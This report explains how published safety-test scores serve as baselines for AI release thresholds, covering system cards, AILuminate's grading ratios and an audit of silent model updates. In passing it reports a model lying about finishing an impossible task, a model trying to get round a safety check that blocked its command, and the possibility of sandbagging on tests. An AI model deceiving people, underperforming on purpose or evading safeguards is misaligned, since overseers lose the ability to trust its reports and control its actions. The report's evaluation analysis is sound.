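# Published Baseline Scores as Reference Points for AI Safety Thresholds

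## What a baseline score is and why safety tests need one

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety testing, a baseline score is the published test result of an existing model, called the reference model, with which testers compare a new model. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for how often it gives harmful answers and how much dangerous knowledge or skill it has. They report the results at release in a document called a system card, often in a table alongside earlier models' scores. Benchmark organisations also publish such scores, and some regulators rely on them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, gives weight to whether a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one.

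### From prompt to published number

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model responds harmfully to harmful requests. The developer first needs a prompt set, say 1,200 requests with 100 in each of twelve hazard categories. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, has twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and defamation (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025).

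A harness, the software around the model in a test, then delivers the prompts, supplies tools and context, and records the output. Commercial models usually sit behind filters that block some requests, so the harness also determines whether a test covers the model alone or the model with its filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests for disallowed content on the model with those outer safeguards removed. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark with scores from 0 to 1, two models scored a perfect 1.00 only because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached them. Those two scores are evidence about the filter, not about what the models would have written without it.

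The tester next chooses the sampling settings, which control how the model generates responses. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Temperature controls the amount of randomness, and the tester also decides how many attempts to allow per prompt. The example allows one attempt, which gives 1,200 responses.

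A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether each response breaks the test's safety standard. Judges make mistakes, and in AILuminate they were the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed. Here the judge finds 24 violations. The violation rate is the share of responses that the judge counts as violations:

24 ÷ 1,200 × 100% = 2%

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring in symbols. A system L with configuration φ turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P; φ), and a judge J assigns that response a 1 or a 0. The score is the average of these values. The paper is about the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that an attempt to elicit a harmful response succeeded, but the same reasoning applies here. In both cases, the tester wants to know something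 that no finite test can observe directly: the probability that the system would violate the standard across the whole population of requests that matter. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand, and the 2% is an estimate of it.

### Why 2% does not settle a release

A reader cannot tell from the 2% figure alone whether it is low enough, partly because it is an average. There might be two violations in each category, or all 24 might be in self-harm, which would then have a 24% violation rate.

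The rate also depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. OpenAI builds its main test set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. In the same system card, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe output on 1.8% of the hard prompts for hate, a category into which OpenAI had just merged harassment. OpenAI also took past ChatGPT conversations, regenerated the last response in each with the new model, and labelled the results automatically to forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns, which is less than 0.01%. The two categories overlap but are not identical, so the ratio of roughly two hundred to one is only indicative, but 1.8% would still greatly overstate the rate in daily use.

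A benchmark can also understate the violation rate. Ghosh and colleagues caution that an expert who adapted an attack to one particular model would get a substantially higher rate than their benchmark finds. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026), reports an Anthropic paper which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a user can shift the context step by step. The 2% rate therefore doesn't predict how often violations will occur in use, and a determined attacker could get a higher rate.

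### Four things to compare it with

Most developers first compare a new model with their own previous one. This shows whether the new model is worse than the one it replaces, and the developer can run both on the same prompts. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse.) Often, though, the result depends on which earlier model the reader chooses for comparison. In the extremism category of the GPT-5.6 card, where higher scores are safer, Sol scored 0.962, which was better than GPT-5.5 (0.925) but worse than GPT-5.4 (1.000).

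Using an earlier model as the baseline gives no reason to think that model's risk was acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let absolute risk rise undetected. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly objects that many developer safety frameworks compare new models with earlier AI systems instead of with people or a world without AI, and so risk treating growing potential for harm as ordinary progress.

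A shared reference model helps people outside a company compare the safety of different developers' models. If every developer compares a new model only with its own last one, outsiders can't tell whose model is safer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A shared reference model, tested in the same way for everyone, avoids much of this problem, and AILuminate sets most of its grades by one. The choice of reference model still matters a great deal, because almost any model looks safe compared with the worst ones available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to comparing a new model with every available model, because some widely distributed ones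 lack sufficient safeguards and can already do significant harm.

Human experts provide another kind of baseline, mostly in tests of dangerous knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about virology research and laboratory work, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Unlike a previous model's score, this baseline compares the model with the people whose skill was until recently hard to obtain. The comparison does not show how much help a real user would get, because SecureBio ran the test with some safeguards off and left refused questions out of the score. The invented model's 2% has no obvious expert baseline, because there is no agreed rate at which experts should comply with harmful requests.

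Finally, a threshold can be a fixed number, which older industries use with some confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator can use a limit like that to judge whether a product is safe enough, whatever other manufacturers are doing. But the aviation figure limits the probability of a catastrophe, whereas a violation rate measures how often a model responds badly to a chosen list of prompts. To defend 1% or 3% as the right ceiling for the invented model, someone would need to explain how violations on that list translate into harm, and for most tests no such explanation exists.

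Only comparisons with an earlier model or a shared reference model depend on a baseline score, so the report focuses on them from here on. It discusses thresholds set as fixed numbers mainly as the alternative.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

To decide from a comparison of scores whether a model passes, someone has to set a pass mark, or threshold. A fixed threshold is a number that does not depend on any other model's score. A relative threshold is set as a ratio to a baseline score or as a permitted difference from it. Many relative thresholds include a tolerance, which is how much worse than the baseline a model may score and still pass.

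The invented model's 2% violation rate can pass or fail depending on which kind applies. The table compares it with two possible baselines, one from a reference model with 12 violations in 1,200 responses (1%) and one from a reference model with 36 (3%).

| Pass mark | Result if the baseline is 1% | Result if the baseline is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: at most 2.5% | Pass | Pass |
| Fixed: at most 1% | Fail | Fail |
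| Relative: at most 0.5 percentage points above the baseline | Fail (limit 1.5%) | Pass (limit 3.5%) |
| Relative: at most 2 percentage points above the baseline | Pass (limit 3%) | Pass (limit 5%) |
| Relative: at most 1.5 times the baseline | Fail (limit 1.5%) | Pass (limit 4.5%) |

Against the 1% baseline, the model meets the looser fixed limit but fails the half-point tolerance. Against the 3% baseline, the same model meets every relative limit but fails the stricter fixed limit.

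The two-point tolerance comes from *ReSI* (2026), which describes a procedure for improving a model's safety over repeated rounds of training. If the model's attack success rate on one set of jailbreak prompts was already under 5% before training, the retrained model may score up to 2 percentage points worse on that set, as long as it improves on a second set of attacks. This allows the rate to increase by half from a baseline of 4%, or to triple from a baseline of 1%. A tolerance set as a ratio would instead become very tight in absolute terms as the baseline approaches zero.

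Real schemes often blur the distinction between fixed limits and limits set relative to a baseline. AILuminate uses a fixed limit of 0.1% for its top grade (at most one violation in 1,200 responses) and ratios to a baseline for the rest. A fixed limit can also be derived from a baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that used the best public models' scores on a coding benchmark to choose 50% accuracy as the point at which its own models would trigger a full set of dangerous-capability tests. That threshold stays the same when other models improve. For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose using a trend instead of a single reference model, by estimating the past trend in the rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model departs from it.

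Sometimes a developer states no mark in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision that its new model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed the decision. Without a mark set in advance, a developer can use baselines to inform its judgement but is not bound by them.

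### Which direction is better

Readers of these tables have to check whether a higher or lower score is better. Lower is better for violation rates and attack success rates, but many developers publish the complement, for which higher is better. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, which corresponds to a violation rate of 1.24%. The invented model's harmless response rate would be 98%. Scores that include partial credit are harder to convert. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a score of 0.98 on 1,200 prompts could mean 24 fully harmful answers or 48 partial ones.

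A low violation rate is good only if the model remains useful, since a model that refused every request would score zero. Developers therefore often report a second measure alongside it. For example, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and unnecessarily refuses fewer harmless ones.

Scores on tests of dangerous capability are harder to interpret. A low score on a virology test means less risk if the model lacks the knowledge, but it can also mean that the test harness worked poorly, that the testers gave the model too few attempts, or that the model declined to answer. If a model refused half the questions and got 61% of the others right, a tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would report 30.5%, even though anyone who got past the refusals could still draw on the model's knowledge. SecureBio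 guards against this misreading by excluding refused answers.

A model might also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below its predecessor on some biological tests, thezvi raised this possibility in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), though more from a general concern about sandbagging than from anything in the scores. Sandbagging is difficult to rule out from a table of results. All these faults make a model look less dangerous than it is, so if the testers examined the reference model more carefully than the new one, the comparison will show a safety improvement that never happened.

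### When the comparison holds

Two questions therefore need answers before anyone judges a system against a baseline. The first is whether the two scores measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial, where no one would accept a new treatment as superior because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw. To avoid it, the quantities that the two scores are meant to measure must be worth comparing, and each score must be a valid measurement of its own quantity.

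A baseline score can also go out of date. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.6 card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not treat scores from outside the card's table as directly comparable with those in it. Anthropic likewise replaced a small share of its prompts between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. A stale baseline is one that no longer matches what a like-for-like test would find today, and using it can reverse a result. If the reference model's published 1% would be 2.5% with this year's prompts and judge, then the invented model, at 2%, is safer than its predecessor on that test, even though the published score makes it look twice as bad.

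## How baseline scores are collected and published

Baseline scores usually come from tests run for other purposes, such as preparing a model for release, ranking it or showing that a new benchmark works. Later testers reuse the scores for comparison. How useful a score is to them depends on who ran the original test, what access they had to the model and how much they wrote down.

### Who runs the tests

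Most baselines for safety tests come from developers' system cards. Unlike outsiders, developers can test a model before release, with the outer filters off, on prompts taken from their users' conversations. OpenAI does this for its Production Benchmarks, the set of difficult conversations behind the main safety table in its cards. According to the GPT-5 card, these conversations run over many turns and in several languages, and language models grade the responses against OpenAI's policies. Outsiders can read the average scores but can't repeat the test, because the conversations come from private user data.

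Developers also invite outside organisations to test a model before release, and publish the results in the system card. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested two pre-release versions with the biological content filters disabled. These differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on that model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo's baselines included pre-release versions of earlier models, so anyone who reuses the 7% figure should check which version of GPT-5.4 it describes.

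Benchmark organisations such as MLCommons run their own official tests, using the same prompts and judge for every developer's model. Researchers who publish a new benchmark usually test a range of existing models on it, and their results provide more baselines. These researchers mostly use the same access as any customer, through a company's API (the interface that lets other software send prompts to a model), or run downloadable models on their own computers.

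The harness can make a large difference to a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap came from different harnesses. A new model that scored 55 would rank above or below LLaMA 65B depending on which published score the tester used.

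Every Eval Ever is a repository that collects other people's results and runs no tests of its own. Each record has fields for who ran the evaluation, whether they were the developer or a third party, whether the score comes from a test log or a published table, and which hosting service or software ran the model. Other fields cover temperature, the number of samples and whether a lower score is better. Contributors can attach the individual prompts and responses. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats.

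Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude existing results. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record lists it as missing instead of giving a default value. The repository therefore can't supply details missing from an old score's source, but it shows which ones are missing. It also keeps conflicting results side by side, including both scores for LLaMA 65B.

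The best-documented records come straight from a harness's logs. The project converts logs from three widely used harnesses, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. The institute's Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for that harness. It mainly shares the means to run a test, so someone who still has access to the old model can measure it again instead of relying on an old score.

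### Copying an old score or running the old model again

A tester who wants a baseline can copy the published score or re-run the old model beside the new one. Copying requires no new test of the old model and works even when that model is no longer available, but any difference between the two tests can then affect the comparison. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, compares two scores on a jailbreak test where higher is safer. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, and an October version of GPT-5 scored 0.850, a figure OpenAI credited to the previous card. OpenAI found that grader faults had caused some of GPT-5.2 Instant's errors. It is unclear whether the same faults had lowered the older score, and the 0.028 gap could depend on whether they did.

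Re-running the old model means both models are tested with the same prompts, judge and settings, but the old model may have changed since its release. In each of its system cards from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. These values help a customer decide whether to switch from the model on sale today. A regulator who accepted the earlier model based on its launch results might instead want the launch version as the reference model.

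As an intermediate option, a developer that has kept the old model's responses can have the new judge grade them again. This removes differences between judges and still evaluates the model as it was, but it doesn't help if the prompts have also changed.

### GPT-5.2 in three system cards

OpenAI includes several earlier models in each safety table, so a reader can follow one model's score from card to card. GPT-5.2 Thinking appeared as the new model in December 2025, then as a reference model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, and in the GPT-5.5 card in April. The table shows its scores on the Production Benchmarks, measured as the share of responses the judge found safe, next to those of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

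| Category | GPT-5.2, December | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.2, April | GPT-5.4, March and April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Violence | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.831 |
| Self-harm | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 |
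| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | no separate score | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.2's violation rate for violence more than doubled, from 4.7% in December to 9.1% in March and 12.3% in April. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from new prompts, a changed grader, changes to the model or chance.

The changes also affect how GPT-5.4 compares with GPT-5.2. On hate, GPT-5.4 scored 3.6 points below GPT-5.2 in March and 1.6 points above it in April, although its own score was 0.943 both times. The result for sexual content involving minors reversed in the same way. Under a rule that allowed a new model to score up to three points below its predecessor, GPT-5.4 would have failed on hate against the March baseline and passed against the April one. In March OpenAI also reported a statistically significant improvement over GPT-5.2 on nonviolent illicit behaviour, but the lead fell from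 7.7 points that month to 0.7 in April.

The April table probably mixes copied scores with new ones. All nine of GPT-5.4's scores match the March card to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a fresh run because models generate text partly at random. Seven of the nine scores changed for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI most likely copied the GPT-5.4 column and recalculated most of the other two, but it doesn't say which scores it re-ran. A reader who assumes that all four columns came from a single test could be comparing results from different prompts or graders.

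OpenAI was more open about HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely models answer health questions. In the April card, it said it had changed the implementation and recomputed earlier models' scores. Not counting a new adjustment for length, GPT-5.4's score fell from 62.6 to 55.7 and GPT-5.2's from 63.3 to 60.7, widening the gap between them from 0.7 points to 5. GPT-5.4's average answer also shrank by about a third, from 3,311 characters to 2,275, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. This suggests that OpenAI generated new answers from GPT-5.4, and that either the model or its settings had changed since March.

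Re-running an old model sometimes fails to reproduce its original behavior. In its March forecast from regenerated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with the harassment policy, compared with 99.9441% for GPT-5.2 in the same conversations. In April, OpenAI regenerated GPT-5.4's own responses and got rates that differed from those in the model's real traffic. It acknowledged that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. Some of the small improvement in March may therefore have come from the estimation method.

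### The GPT-6 Astra card and other developers' practice

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, as the GPT-5.6 card did, against comparing its scores directly with those from earlier cards. Its reference models vary by test. GPT-5.6 Sol appears throughout, with GPT-5.5 added in the jailbreak and health tables and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in some others.

Some of these baselines are low by design. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having other models look for prompts that defeated its earlier models. GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the low scores are expected because of how the prompts were found, and that they don't represent real traffic. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used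 in Astra's training. The comparison is good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on earlier models. But 5.8% would be a poor baseline for another developer's model, because nobody selected the prompts for their success against that model.

OpenAI discloses more about the test conditions for several tests of the model's own conduct than it does for the Production Benchmarks. It says whether safeguards were on, and it gives many of the results at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model think longest before answering. One table also compares results with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol produced harmful or unauthorised outcomes in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. Astra's rate was therefore more than four-fifths lower than Sol's without the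 policy, but only a little over three-fifths lower with the policy, which is the normal setting for users.

A baseline can change within a single card. On 3 September OpenAI reported that in 5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a safety check that had just blocked its command. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix with a figure of 7.3%, from a slightly updated version of the test. A new model with a rate of 6% would be worse than Sol on the first version but better on the second. Also on 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test. It recorded both changes in a dated log at the top of the card, but anyone who had already copied the original HealthBench scores would still have the wrong baseline.

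Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed public safety documents in *Silent Updates* and found that other developers also compare new models mainly with their own predecessors. Anthropic compares Claude Opus 4.7 with earlier Opus models, and Meta compares Llama 4 with Llama 3.3. Google reports the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as changes from Gemini 3 Pro. A change shows whether a model improved on its predecessor, but later testers can reuse it only if they also know the predecessor's score. In its model card for Grok 4.1, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting, which again shows that published baselines need checking before reuse.

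### The "Silent Updates" audit

All these comparisons depend on knowing which model a score belongs to. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far public information makes that possible. They define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The company might change the model itself, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), a safety filter or the rules that route requests to different models. The product keeps its name and its old safety score, even though the score may no longer describe it.

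The audit covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Its 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, were in seven groups: version names, change logs, whether chatbot and API models match, retirement of old models, traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, with more than 270 entries of evidence supporting the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score.

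Seven of the questions concern safety evaluations. They cover whether the provider identifies the exact version it tested, whether an outsider can trace the model behind the API to a published evaluation, and whether the provider repeats and republishes the evaluation after an update. They also cover whether the provider describes safety differences between versions and between tiers (such as standard and mini), ties its usage policy to particular versions, and publishes numerical results.

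No provider let outsiders trace its API to an evaluation, and none tied its usage policy to a version. The table shows the results for the other five questions, with each provider's total across the whole audit. The percentages are out of the points available to each provider, since some questions did not apply to every provider.

| Provider | Total points | Exact version identified | Re-evaluated after updates | Versions compared | Tiers compared | Numerical results |
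|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 (62.2%) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | 22 (62.9%) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 20 (54.1%) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 18 (48.6%) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 15 (40.5%) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | 15 (40.5%) | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 15 (40.5%) | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI21 | 12 (34.3%) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
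| Meta | 8 (21.6%) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Providers averaged 16.4 points. A provider's point total is a poor guide to whether its scores can serve as baselines, because Meta came last overall but met as many of the safety-evaluation criteria as OpenAI, which had the most points. The six providers credited for re-evaluation document new tests at major releases, but this doesn't establish that they test again after changing a filter or system prompt.

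OpenAI published a forty-page card for GPT-5 with scores for systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which of them produced the scores. Anthropic comes closest to linking its scores to a specific API version. It says that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, which has a fixed name in the API. But some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so not every score in the card describes the released model.

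A model name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's API name deepseek-chat referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers had dated or numbered version names, but only five documented a way to fix an exact version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. Eight kept a change log, but only three or four used it to describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both counts), and two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven providers with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot ran.

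Outsiders who re-run the old model to fill these gaps face further obstacles. Six of the nine providers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or might do so. Only Cohere's terms mention it outright, while the other five have broad clauses about competing products that Abraham and Bucknall read as possibly covering it. Providers also withdraw old models. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, though Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. But a hosting service may not offer quite the same system. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

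Abraham and Bucknall scored seven such hosting services separately, on four criteria. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate shows that a hosting service can technically give testers a way to confirm that a model is identical to the one they tested. It labels each deployed model with a content hash, a code computed from the model's files, which testers can record and check later.

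The audit covers only public information. A developer may keep good internal records of which version produced which score, so its own comparisons may be sound. The findings therefore matter most to regulators, customers and rival developers, who have only the published number. The audit is also small and used one scorer, and nobody has yet tested whether a second scorer would reach the same totals.

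Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full new evaluation after a large shift in capability or refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged notice after a change to a component such as a filter. They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. Under such a system, outsiders would at least know when a reference model had changed enough to put its baseline in doubt.

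### What a score needs on record

A later tester can reuse a score only if its publisher records nine details. The table gives these details for the invented model with 24 violations in 1,200 responses and compares them with what OpenAI published alongside the main safety table for GPT-5.5.

| Item | Entry for the invented model | Published for GPT-5.5's main safety table |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Dated name that the API accepts | Product name only |
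| Prompt set version | Name and version of the 1,200 prompts | Name only |
| System prompt | Full text, or "none" | No |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit | No |
| Attempts | One per prompt | No |
| Judge and version | Exact grader model and its instructions | No |
| Cutoff | What counts as a violation | In outline: output that OpenAI's policy disallows |
| Counts | 24 of 1,200 | No |
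| Date | Day of the test | Publication date of the card only |

A prompt set's name doesn't reliably identify it without a version number. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.811 on Agent JSK, a test with attacks hidden in simulated email connectors. OpenAI's March system card listed a score of 0.781 for the same model on a test of attacks in connectors. The two tests are probably the same, but a reader can't tell whether the prompts changed.

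The judge's version matters because judges apply policies and sometimes misapply them. GPT-5.5's score of 0.868 on hate has an asterisk because OpenAI investigated and found that the score resulted from requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. Using 0.868 as a baseline without that caveat would make the next model's target too easy.

The severity cutoff can change a rate by a factor of more than a hundred. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports a simulation in which GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model in the same family, worked through 50,319 coding tasks while a monitor graded any misconduct by severity. The monitor raised flags at severity 3 or above in 0.083% of tasks and at severity 1 or 2 in 14.80%. For this simulation, OpenAI also gave the number of flags at severity 3 or above, 42 for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can check the percentages and judge how much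 depends on a few cases.

Without counts, readers can't tell whether a lower score reflects chance or a real decline. GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 on extremism, where all three earlier models scored 1.000. Its score could mean 3 unsafe responses in 40, which might be bad luck, or 75 in 1,000, which would be a serious decline.

Among these items, the evidence of omission is strongest for the exact model version, which only one provider in nine published, and only in part. Batzner and colleagues report that leaderboards frequently omit temperature, the number of samples and similar settings. OpenAI's main safety tables also omit these, along with the grader's version and the number of prompts. Developers have a good reason to keep the prompts secret, since a model trained on them would score well without being safer. But none of the nine items requires publishing the prompts, and a version number for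 the prompt set or a content hash like Replicate's would be enough.

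## Grades set as a ratio to a reference system

MLCommons's AILuminate is the clearest public case of a shared baseline that sets grades. It avoids many of these gaps because MLCommons tests the reference systems itself. MLCommons released version 1.0 on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). It intends the grades for policymakers and for companies that build or buy chatbots.

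### How MLCommons tests a system

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of the twelve hazards. Each prompt is a single message. Half are written as if by a user who asks outright for something harmful, and half as if by a user who knows a little about chatbots' safeguards and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret, but developers can prepare with a practice set of the same size, drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons also holds some prompts in reserve. It can rotate these into the official test and check whether a system does worse on prompts it has never seen.

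The judge is an ensemble of language models. Each model decides whether a response violates the standard, and a rule combines their decisions. To train some of these models, MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample and used the majority label. Ghosh and colleagues don't disclose the models or the combining rule, because a developer could use them to filter its own chatbot's responses and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

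MLCommons grades whole systems, including any filters. According to its FAQ, any change that affects the responses, such as a new system prompt or temperature, creates a different system that needs its own test.

### From violation rate to grade

The score S is the violation rate, as a percentage. MLCommons divides it by the reference system's score to get the relative ratio S*:

S* = S of the tested system ÷ S of the reference system

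A ratio of 2 means that the tested system violates the standard twice as often as the reference. There are five grades.

| Grade | Condition | Type of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | Fixed |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | Relative |
| Good | S* is above 0.5 and below 1.5 | Relative |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 and below 3 | Relative |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | Relative |

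Each system gets an overall grade and one for each hazard. Excellent allows at most 12 violations in the full test, or one in a single hazard. One system graded Good can have almost three times as many violations as another.

### How MLCommons chooses the reference

Ghosh and colleagues call a system accessible if it has relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and open weights are ones that people can download and run themselves. The reference score is the higher of the two lowest violation rates among accessible systems.

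This rule guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better. The system with the higher violation rate has a ratio of exactly 1, which is Good, and the other system's ratio is 1 or less. If MLCommons used the lower rate instead, the system with the higher rate would drop to Fair whenever it had at least 1.5 times as many violations as the other.

Using the higher rate also stops one overcautious model from setting the standard alone. AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness, so a small open model that refused nearly everything could be one of the two reference models. The other model's higher rate would still be the reference score. In its FAQ, MLCommons considers such overcautious systems outliers.

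For each hazard, MLCommons again takes the higher of the two systems' rates. The references for different hazards can therefore come from different systems, and every one of them can be higher than either system's overall rate. Suppose model A has a violation rate of 0.5% on six hazards and 2% on the other six, while model B has the opposite pattern. Both have an overall rate of 1.25%, but the reference for every hazard is 2%. A third system with a rate of 1.9% on all twelve hazards would be graded Good on each hazard (a ratio of 0.95) but Fair overall (a ratio of 1.52).

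### What happens when the reference improves

Suppose the two best accessible systems have violation rates of 1.0% and 1.4%, so the reference score is 1.4%. A new system has 228 violations in 12,000 responses, or 1.9%. Its ratio is 1.9 ÷ 1.4 = 1.36, so it is graded Good. Later, safer small models bring the reference score down to 0.8%. The same system now has a ratio of 1.9 ÷ 0.8 = 2.4 and is graded Fair, although its responses haven't changed.

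The table shows the limits for these and two other reference scores. The highest, 15.4%, is roughly the one behind MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark.

| Reference score | Very Good | Good | Fair | Grade of a system at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | At most 7.7% | Below 23.1% | Below 46.3% | Very Good |
| 1.4% | At most 0.7% | Below 2.1% | Below 4.2% | Good |
| 0.8% | At most 0.4% | Below 1.2% | Below 2.4% | Fair |
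| 0.2% | At most 0.1% | Below 0.3% | Below 0.6% | Poor |

If the reference score fell to 0.2%, the limit for Very Good would be half of that, or 0.1%, the same as the fixed limit for Excellent. Any system that qualified for Very Good would then also qualify for Excellent, making the lower grade redundant. If the reference score fell further, to 0.05%, a system at 0.1% would have twice as many violations as the reference and would meet the conditions for both Excellent and Fair. This overlap is a long way off, because Ghosh and colleagues deliberately set the Excellent limit beyond what systems could achieve at the time.

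### The published grades

By September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English grades for 15 systems.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with output filter, Mistral Large with output filter |
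| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

Filtering raised both Mistral models from Fair to Good. OLMo, from a nonprofit developer, was older and had less safety training, so MLCommons included it as a control to show how hard the test was. All 15 systems date from 2024, so the list is little help in choosing between current models.

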